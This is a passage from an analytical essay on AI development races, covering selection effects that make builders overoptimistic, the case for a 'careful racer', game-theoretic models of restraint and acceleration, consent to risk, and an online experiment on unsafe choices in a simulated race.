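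The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told his colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project.

### Who joins and who leaves

A vote among those able to build a technology would also leave out people who had decided early that it was too dangerous and never learned how to build it. Even if everyone's errors were random, the voters would be too optimistic on average.

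Suppose that 1,000 engineers consider joining a project whose true value is −1, and that their estimates vary as before. Their estimates are correct on average. About 159 of them think the project is worthwhile and join it. They value it at about +0.5 on average, while the 841 who stay away value it at about −1.3. Everyone who joins has overestimated the project, although none of the engineers was biased towards optimism.

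Each of the 159 may then make another honest mistake by taking her intelligent colleagues' agreement as evidence that she is right. But people who disagreed would not have joined, so the agreement is very weak evidence.

Departures have a similar effect. Suppose the staff of a company have estimates of the risk of catastrophe that are spread evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, with an average of 10 per cent. If everyone whose estimate is above 15 per cent resigns, the average falls to 7.5 per cent, though no one has changed their mind.

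Investors add to this selection. Hogarth and Karelaia note in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* that venture capitalists look for self-confidence in a founder, among other qualities. A founder who thought her technology should wait ten years would have little to offer them. Their money therefore tends to go to the more hopeful founders, and founders are already more hopeful than most engineers.

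AI company leaders do not fit this account perfectly, since Altman was publicly worried about superhuman AI before he helped found OpenAI. Selection may have depended on how founders judged their own ability to build AI safely. Among people who think AI is very dangerous, those who believe they could build it more safely than others have a reason to start a company that the rest lack. If people can't judge this ability accurately, those who start companies will tend to be the ones who overestimate it.

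The same thing can happen when one person chooses between plans. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that someone who picks the plan she thinks is most likely to succeed will tend to pick one whose chances she has overestimated. For example, if three plans are equally good and her errors have a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will seem, on average, about 0.85 better than it is.

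### Entering a contest

In 1999, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment on whether people enter too many contests because they overrate themselves. Danková and Servátka (2019) describe the design and their attempt to replicate the result in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*.

In each round, each member of a group of 12 to 16 people started with 10 dollars and decided whether to enter a market without knowing what the others had chosen. The market had room for two, four, six or eight entrants. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared 50 dollars, and every other entrant lost 10. In half the rounds, chance determined the ranking. In the other half, it depended on how well participants did on puzzles or a trivia quiz, which they completed only after making all their decisions. In some sessions, the participants had volunteered knowing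 that skill at trivia would affect their earnings.

Five surplus entrants were enough to eliminate a group's profit. The table shows the entrants' average combined profit per round, in dollars.

| | Chance decides the ranking | Skill decides the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all sessions | 16.87 | −1.56 |
| Original, trivia volunteers | 13.96 | −13.13 |
| Replication, all sessions | 29.27 | 26.15 |
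| Replication, trivia volunteers | 33.33 | 28.54 |

In the original experiment, about two more people entered each round when skill mattered, which explains the fall from 16.87 to −1.56 dollars. Most participants predicted the number of entrants accurately, so they seem to have expected others to lose money but not themselves. The trivia volunteers did worst. They apparently knew they were good at trivia but forgot that the other volunteers probably were too.

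People who start companies may make the same mistake. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) found in *What Competition?* that founders, people who had considered founding a firm but had not, and participants in an experiment all based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the competition. The founder of an AI laboratory may be right that he is exceptionally able and still overestimate his chance of winning, because his rivals are exceptional too.

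The replication casts doubt on how general the original result is. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka recruited 59 men and 59 women and found no clear difference in profit between ranking by skill and ranking by chance. They again found none in a second experiment, in which the skill was adding numbers. Trivia volunteers entered less often than other participants, mainly because the women among them stayed out more. This was sensible, since those women did worse on the quiz than the men.

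Other evidence is more favourable. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* reports an experiment in which overconfidence increased entry when skill decided the result, but not when chance did. Participants were also attracted to uncertain odds when their own skill was involved, which increased entry even without overconfidence.

Hogarth and Karelaia question whether higher entry shows overconfidence. When chance decides who wins one of two places, everyone has equal reason to enter, but when skill decides, people who think they are good have more reason than others, and some of them will be mistaken. In one of their simulations of a market with few places, 0.1 per cent of people entered when they knew nothing about their own skill, and 6.7 per cent entered when they had a good but imperfect idea of it. In another, 22 per cent of those who entered failed, even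 though people underestimated their own skill on average.

This supports the idea that selection is enough to produce too many entrants, but it doesn't fully explain the original experiment. The trivia volunteers lost money on average by entering, which would not have happened if they had judged their chances without bias.

Selection also makes surveys of entrepreneurs hard to interpret. In a 1988 survey that Hogarth and Karelaia cite, 81 per cent of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave themselves at least a 70 per cent chance of success, while only 39 per cent gave a business like theirs such good chances. The survey left out people who had considered starting a business and decided against it, so it cannot show that people who consider starting one tend to be overconfident.

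### Numbers too large to feel

Even people who estimate a risk correctly may give it too little weight, because concern grows much more slowly than the number of lives at stake. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity* or *scope neglect*. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, regardless of how many birds there are.

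People also seem to respond weakly to scale when human lives are at stake. When researchers described a risk from drinking water as about 600 times larger, people offered only four times as much money to remove it, $15.23 instead of $3.78. Another study found no difference when the number of lives saved rose tenfold.

If concern always grew as slowly as in the water study, eight billion deaths would weigh only about 140 times as much as one, and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would seem little worse than the certain death of one stranger. A founder who can easily picture the company he hopes to build might accept that risk without being unusually callous. But this extrapolates very far from what people say they would pay for cleaner water, and racers may think more carefully about extinction than survey respondents do about a tax.

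Extinction would also kill the founder and his family, whom he can easily picture. Scope insensitivity should therefore matter more for disasters that he expects to survive. It may also make people care too little about the lives a new technology could save, and so make them less inclined to hurry.

A related bias affects estimates of the risk itself. In experiments by Finucane and colleagues, which Yudkowsky also describes, people who read about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power then judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Yudkowsky admits to a similar mistake. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected AI to bring the greatest benefits and felt no anxiety about it. He changed his mind after studying the problems in detail. People may make this mistake without wanting any particular answer, but it is hard to distinguish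 from wishful thinking in someone who hopes to build the technology.

### Critics select themselves too

If builders are the people who worry least, the most vocal critics are probably the people who worry most. Suppose that the 159 most pessimistic of the 1,000 engineers become campaigners against the project. On average, they value it at about −2.5, while the builders value it at +0.5. The true value is −1, so both averages are wrong by the same amount. Selection therefore gives us no reason to trust critics' estimates more than builders'.

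But their errors have different consequences, because one builder who overestimates a technology can build it even if everyone else thinks it is a mistake, while one critic who underestimates it usually cannot stop a builder. If the project were worth +1 instead, the most pessimistic engineers would still oppose it, but the others would go ahead and everyone would benefit.

Critics would have as much influence as builders if each critic had a veto. Bostrom and colleagues call people with this power *spoilers*, and give the example of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, any of which can block a resolution. Good projects would then fail too often, for the same reason that bad projects go ahead too often when no one has a veto.

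In a technology race, the builders are often the potential spoilers. Suppose that five states could sign a treaty to slow down, which would be worth +1 to the world but would work only if all five signed. Each state has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the treaty harmful, so the probability that at least one refuses is again 58 per cent.

The asymmetry is smaller for technologies that nobody can build alone. Thomas Austin needed only a ship and some rabbits, but an AI company needs thousands of staff, billions of dollars and advanced chips. An unusually optimistic founder has to find enough people who share his optimism or will help him for other reasons. A government can also shut down a company in its own country, though not one in another country.

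## The view that racers mean what they say and may be right

A founder who believes she can build a dangerous technology more safely than her rivals is sometimes correct. If somebody will build it whatever she does, she may protect everyone by building it first. On this view, racers mean it when they say they want what is best for humanity, and they race because they think racing is the way to achieve it.

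### The case for a careful racer

Anthropic argues for this view in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its AI models to have. It acknowledges that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead to developers who care less about safety.

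The bet makes sense only if a developer's care changes the odds. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what is going on inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for working on the most powerful systems, even though a university could study AI safety without joining the race. The worst problems may appear only in AI that is close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to learn how each method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

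A leading company can also influence its rivals. Amodei, who calls this a "race to the top", says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Staying out of the race can also do harm. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support for the essay's plan to slow down without stopping.

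Much of this case depends on the claim that powerful AI will arrive "regardless". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". But even if powerful AI is inevitable, one more competitor could make it arrive years sooner, which matters if safety researchers could have used those years.

### The net effect of joining

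Taking part is right, on this argument, if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe. Let r be the risk if the careful firm stays out. If the firm joins, it wins with probability q and then runs a risk of c. Otherwise a rival wins and runs a risk of r′, which may differ from r because the firm's presence has changed the race. Joining lowers the total risk if

qc + (1 − q)r′ < r.

Suppose r is 20 per cent, and the careful firm would have a one-in-four chance of winning and run a 10 per cent risk. Suppose also that each year of safety work cuts the rivals' risk by a tenth of its current level, as in some examples based on Bostrom's formula.

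If joining brings the launch forward by one year, the rivals lose a year of safety work and their risk rises to 20/0.9, or 22.2 per cent. The total risk is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 22.2 = 19.2 per cent, so joining does some good. If joining brings the launch forward by two years, the rivals' risk is 24.7 per cent and the total is 21 per cent, so the world would be safer without the firm, even though it is much more careful than its rivals. Joining leaves the total risk unchanged if it speeds up the race by about a year and a half.

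| What happens | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 20% | 20% |
| It joins, and the launch comes one year sooner | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| It joins, and the launch comes two years sooner | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Two years sooner, but rivals copy its precautions and cut their risk by a tenth | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Two years sooner, but safety work in those years would have cut the risk by only 1% a year | 20.4% | 17.8% |

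The fourth row shows how a race to the top could still justify joining. The last row shows another defence, that time lost early in a race may not be worth much. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

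He also thinks this has changed. Today's models are a "gold mine" for safety research, he writes, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a company that speeds up the race now does more harm than one that did so in 2023, and it must be more careful than its rivals by a wider margin to make up for that harm.

The firm also has to count the risk it would run with rivals close behind, which might be 15 per cent rather than the 10 per cent it would run if it could take its time. At 15 per cent, joining would raise the total risk to 20.4 per cent even if it brought the launch forward by only one year.

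Nobody knows these numbers for any real company. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Early on, Anthropic did try to limit how much it sped up the race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and did not begin to deploy it until the best public systems had come closer to matching it.

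Its case for being in the lead is weaker than its case for taking part. In a footnote, Amodei concedes that a company can run the race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to race for first place. A company slightly behind the leader could still study powerful models and set an example, and would probably put less pressure on the others to speed up.

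The value of joining also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic describes a range of possibilities, from problems that present methods can mostly solve to problems that nobody can solve. If safety is easy, even careless firms will probably manage it, so a careful one adds little. If safety is impossible, the careful firm's AI is as deadly as anyone else's. Joining then only brings the disaster forward, unless the firm finds proof of the danger and persuades everyone to stop. A careful firm makes the most difference when the difficulty lies between these extremes. Anthropic admits that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so a company could spend years contributing to a disaster while believing that its methods worked.

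### Counting the people who die waiting

Comparing risks leaves out the benefits of an earlier launch. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Someone who gives great weight to the interests of people alive today can hurry out of concern for others.

These benefits can reverse the answer. In the two-year example, joining raises the risk by about one percentage point, which is 82 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. But at 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die in those two years. If a successful launch would prevent nearly all such deaths, launching two years sooner would save an average of 98 million people, allowing for the 21 per cent chance of catastrophe. The firm could then expect joining to save more lives than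 it took, even though it would make extinction more likely.

This result would reverse if the technology prevented only half of the deaths. The earlier launch would then save 49 million people on average, fewer than the 82 million it would kill. The earlier launch would also be a bad choice for anyone who gives much weight to future generations.

Some people who favour speed say that a government which forces AI companies to slow down harms the patients who die waiting for a cure, just as a gunman would harm a patient by keeping the surgeon away. Their opponents reply that the disease, not the government, kills these patients. If a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, nobody accuses her of killing the people it would have saved.

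The dispute is about blame, and doesn't affect which outcome is collectively best, because a death counts the same whether we blame a regulator or a tumour. The size of the risk does matter, and even committed defenders of speed admit that their case relies heavily on the risk being low.

### Two readings of enmity

A racer who wants to save lives may still be dangerous if he badly wants to win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a greedy team may have high enmity because its rival would get the money and fame, and a well-meaning team may have just as much because it believes its rival would use AI to set up a dictatorship.

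A team racing for money and a team racing to keep the wrong people from power will cut the same corners if they place the same value on a rival's success. Suppose that two teams compete, µ is 1 and neither knows how capable anyone is. Each values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and the rival's success at 0.2. Enmity is therefore 0.8, and each team chooses a safety level of 1/(0.8 × 2) = 0.625. The risk of disaster is 37.5 per cent, whether 0.2 represents what remains of a founder's fortune if he loses or the value of a world under the wrong ruler.

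Suppose both teams are well-meaning but have misjudged each other, so the world would do equally well whoever won. Complete safety would then guarantee a good outcome, but because the teams distrust each other, the chance of one is only 62.5 per cent.

The motive matters more when somebody tries to make the race less intense. An agreement to share the profits would lower the greedy team's enmity but would not reassure a team that feared a dictatorship. The fearful team might respond to guarantees about how its rival would use the technology, but those guarantees would not interest the greedy team.

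A firm may also trust its rivals' aims but doubt that they are careful enough. The model accounts for careless rivals through their safety levels, not through enmity, but this distrust can also lead a firm that wants only to reduce the total risk to cut corners. In the one-year example, suppose the careful firm could raise its chance of winning from 25 to 50 per cent by relaxing its precautions, and that this would raise its own risk from 10 to 13 per cent. If its rivals did not react, the total risk would fall from 19.2 to 17.6 per cent, so the firm ought to be less careful. But its rivals may well react by cutting their own precautions. If their risk rose above 27 per cent, the total would exceed 20 per cent, and the firm would have done better to stay out.

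### When every racer says the same

If five companies each join the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. So although the fifth may be right, outsiders can learn very little from a company's confidence in itself.

Inspection would tell them more. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", independent inspectors with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI followed. (Thezvi says that neither company has given them quite that much access, partly to protect its trade secrets.)

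Governments can make the careful racer's argument too. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that such a programme could start the race it was meant to win. They describe a *security dilemma*, in which each state's attempts to protect itself frighten the other into doing the same. In their judgement, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If America raced, it might lose the race or provoke a war, and whoever won might lose control of the AI.

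A rival can see even a proposal to slow down as hostile. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because the plan combined cooperation on safety with continued limits on exports to China.

Someone who fears an authoritarian victory can answer that China might start racing later, and that a democracy that had held back would then have no lead. That is a reason to stay ahead, but not to go as fast as possible. A country with a two-year lead could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, provided its rival did not speed up. Thezvi thinks America's lead is large enough for this, and that America has other ways to slow China down.

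Thezvi also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. In November, Amodei gave three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first reason. If the other two are enough, Amodei would keep building even without rivals, and the careful racer's argument is not his reason for building. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

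### Rivals founded out of distrust

Some of today's competitors exist because their founders distrusted the leading company. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

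The argument then worked against OpenAI. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Amodei left because he feared the company did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. In 2021, he and several former colleagues started Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals.

Each founder may have been right about the company he distrusted. But a firm deciding whether to join should also consider the competitors that its own success will attract. In the one-year example, joining reduces the total risk from 20 to 19.2 per cent. If another company then enters and brings the launch forward by a further year, without changing the first firm's chance of winning, the total rises to 21 per cent. By then the first firm cannot undo the effect of joining by quitting, because the newcomer will carry on without it.

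The careful racer can reply that some newcomers would have entered anyway, because there is a lot of money to be made. The racer can also reply that others may be more careful than the companies they overtake, as Anthropic's founders meant to be, and may push the older companies to improve. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its precautions as well as its speed, but thinks those precautions are still "woefully inadequate" and so don't make up for the added speed.

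### Those who were not asked

Even if all these calculations came out in the racers' favour, they would still be risking other people's lives, and Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks who gave them permission. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and suggests jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two members of his family. The passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström writes that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company's products might endanger.

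Doctors in such cases need the patient's informed consent. Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't fit large engineering projects. Giving everyone affected a veto would let a single person block almost any new technology, but without vetoes some people would face dangers they had never accepted. He therefore asks for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, though no country has held such an election.

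Consent matters more because people disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström thinks present risks are far above that. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

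A careful racer could reply that other drivers are already speeding the taxi towards the gap, and they did not ask the passengers either. Someone who grabs the wheel to make a crash less likely does not need to ask first. This is a good answer if joining the race lowers the risk, as in the one-year example, but in the two-year example the racer would be making a crash more likely without the passengers' consent.

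People who favour speed can point out that nobody asked the sick whether they would accept a delay. Requiring majority consent would give a vote to the sick and to people who want no part in the gamble, but either group could still be outvoted.

Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and one reason he gives for slowing down is that it would allow more time for public debate. This falls short of asking for permission, because Anthropic intends to keep building during the debate. The taxi driver could reasonably say that there was no time to hold a vote before the bridge opened. But the public, unlike an unconscious patient on an emergency ward, can be consulted, and most Americans have already told pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

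## Whether a race leaves the racers a choice

Racers often defend their conduct by saying that they have no real alternative. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up this defense as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't". If a racer would only lose by stopping, incentives explain the race without assuming that anyone is confused. But if a racer would do better by holding back, even by its own selfish standards, something else must be leading it to race, such as wishful thinking or an exaggerated fear of its rivals.

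To judge whether a racer is making a mistake, we have to ask what it can expect if it changes its own conduct, which depends on what its rivals would then do. A race can leave every racer worse off even when nobody makes a mistake, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much trust restraint needs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace for developing AGI and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

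Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The table shows what a country can expect.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Against a careful rival, accelerating gains 24 and costs c. If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 24, each country does best to stay careful as long as the other does. In general, mutual restraint is stable when

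c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, so the danger, c, has to exceed only 30 per cent of the advantage of being first. That advantage is 80 here, so c has to exceed 24.

Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because a country facing a fast rival loses c whatever it does. Each country therefore has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. Call that probability q. Accelerating gains 24 in either case, but it brings on the loss of c only if the rival would otherwise have been careful. Restraint pays if

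q × c > 24.

A greater danger makes restraint easier because each side needs less trust in the other. When the danger, c, is 30, a country must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, but when c is 240, 10 per cent is enough.

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion because he starts with the race already under way. In that case q is zero, and no danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile. The two models differ mainly in whether they allow any chance that the other side will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, wrote that they did not think the world was yet in a race to AGI. If they were right, Tan's result was a warning about what would happen once a race began.

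Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries benefit from ordinary AI until it does. Each country could promise to stay careful until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Suppose c = 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and that a round without AGI gives each country 2 if both are careful and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. By their formula, the promise is then worth keeping if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 40 per cent. Above that, the race will probably end before either country can punish the other for cheating.

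So an agreement is easier to keep while AGI is still some way off. But this example assumes that, in the meantime, the countries profit more when both are careful than when both rush. If both earned more by selling each new system quickly, the agreement could fail even if AGI were very distant.

In both versions, the countries need some way to check on each other, since each will accelerate if it believes the other is about to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

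### A state that would pause alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a model in which a state may prefer to pause even while its rival races. In this model, racing towards superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of it, and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a loss of control reduces each state's payoff by C.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing, and a state racing alone would win 82 per cent of the time. The table shows a state's expected payoff for three values of C.

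| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

A state's best choice depends on C, which is how bad it thinks losing control would be relative to how good a safe victory would be. When C is below about 1.6, the state does better to race whatever its rival does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, it does best to copy its rival. Above about 8.9, it does better to pause, even if its rival races.

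A gap in ability makes agreement harder. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both moved at the same pace. Once C passed about 1.4, that state would pause even if its rival kept racing, but the weaker state would not join the pause until C passed about 3.6. Between those values, the stronger state pauses and the weaker state races, because it would have little chance of winning otherwise.

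These results depend on an unusual definition of a pause, in which one state still builds superintelligence, safely, when both pause. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first, so its pause replaces some of its rival's risky victories with safe ones. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, its restraint would not reduce the danger, and it would do better to race whatever the value of C. The model therefore supports careful development better than it supports the moratorium that the paper's subtitle proposes.

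The paper also claims that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Park summit, both in 2023. But more recent evidence suggests otherwise. America's AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

### What winning would bring

A racer can also misjudge how much the prize is worth. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues, suppose being first is really worth 50, not 100. The gain from accelerating falls from 24 to 9. If c is 10, two countries that value the prize correctly are in an assurance game, but if both think being first is worth 100, they will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

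Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers probably overrate the prize. People who want their country to race often expect AGI to give the winner a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate everyone else. But a country that is slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, so the winner may need a very large lead.

Such a lead would be hard to keep. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its own system on the leading system's answers. Spies can also steal the leading system. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A country that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

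The best reply is that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a large one before anyone can respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as an open question. They add that even if the winner's AI does what the winner intends, the winner would face other dangers, including misuse of AI and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing unwise. In their view, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. A state that expects to be at its rival's mercy has a strong reason to attack before the rival finishes. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

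Together, these arguments narrow the cases in which a state gains by racing. Its rivals may fight to stop it from winning a decisive prize, and a prize that isn't decisive is worth less. There is still a middle case, in which the prize is well worth having but not worth a war. Companies probably face this case most of the time, since a company that falls behind may lose its customers but is unlikely to attack its rivals.

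### Talk that starts races

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs of 3 each if neither side races and 1 each if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so their case for restraint depends on the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. That can't happen in a simple game, where each player chooses without seeing what the other does, but it can happen between real states, which watch each other.

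Suppose a rival would race with probability a if we held back and b if we raced. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − a), and racing has one of 4(1 − b) + b. Restraint is better when b exceeds a by more than one third. For example, if racing raised the probability from 20 to 60 per cent, the expected payoff would be 2.4 for restraint and 2.2 for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on their exact numbers, so the one third is only an illustration.

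Talk of a race can also provoke rivals. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of an AI race could undermine cooperation on developing the technology responsibly. The condition q × c > 24 shows how this could happen. Suppose that c is 30 and each of two countries is 85 per cent sure that the other will be careful, so both hold back. Then a minister in one country falsely claims in a speech that the other has begun to race, and his country's confidence falls to 75 per cent. His country accelerates, and the other does the same when it notices, so the false claim has started a real race.

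People who want to go fast have a reason to make such claims. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has argued against some regulations, such as rules on using copyrighted material, by saying they would harm America's prospects against China. The claim may be true, but it would be useful to the company even if it were false. But if a rival really is racing, keeping quiet about it would not make it stop, and could leave the other side unprepared.

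### An experiment with two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each person to play a company competing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. They also earned points each round. If both chose the safe step, they got 1 point each, and if both chose the unsafe step, they got 2 each. If only one chose the unsafe step, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won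 100 points, worth £2. If they were level, they shared the prize.

A player who won or tied after taking unsafe steps risked a setback, which would wipe out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, for instance, a player who took unsafe steps half the time faced a 30 per cent risk. A player who lost the race could not suffer a setback and kept the points from the rounds.

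Two players who always made the safe choice would tie, and each could expect 59 points, made up of 50 for half the prize and nine from the rounds. Two players who always made the unsafe choice would each have 50 + 18 = 68 points before any setback, so each could expect 68 × (1 − risk). The table gives these expected totals and the share of actual choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

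| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 each | 27.2 each | 6.8 each |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe choices in the experiment | 64% | 56% | 56% |

If players make the same choice in every round, the 10 per cent group faces a deadlock and the other two groups face assurance games. But players could vary their choices, which makes restraint less secure. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose the safe option, one unsafe step would be enough to win. Even in the 90 per cent group, that step would carry only a 10 per cent risk, and the player could expect about 99 points.

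Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. They expected safer play in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafely, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group were somewhat less careful.

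If two players in the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent each took unsafe steps in 56 per cent of rounds, each could expect roughly 30 points, about half of the 59 each would get if both stayed safe. But a player who stayed safe against such a rival would almost certainly lose the race and end up with about 7 points. Rivals can therefore do each other a lot of harm in this game without either misjudging their own interests.

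After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to take an unsafe step if their rival had just taken one. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds were about 2.4 times as high.

The evidence for their title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. In their fullest analysis, players who were behind took more risks when both players had been safe in the previous round, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, neither the rival's last move nor a player's position had an effect clearly distinguishable from chance. Paired players also influence each other throughout the race, so even a strong pattern would not show what caused a particular choice.

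The experiment had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to rivalry. It also does not measure concern for others. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so playing safe protected no one else. An altruist could still have played safe out of kindness, to give her rival a better chance of the prize.

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same race and found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind.

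### When everyone shares the loss

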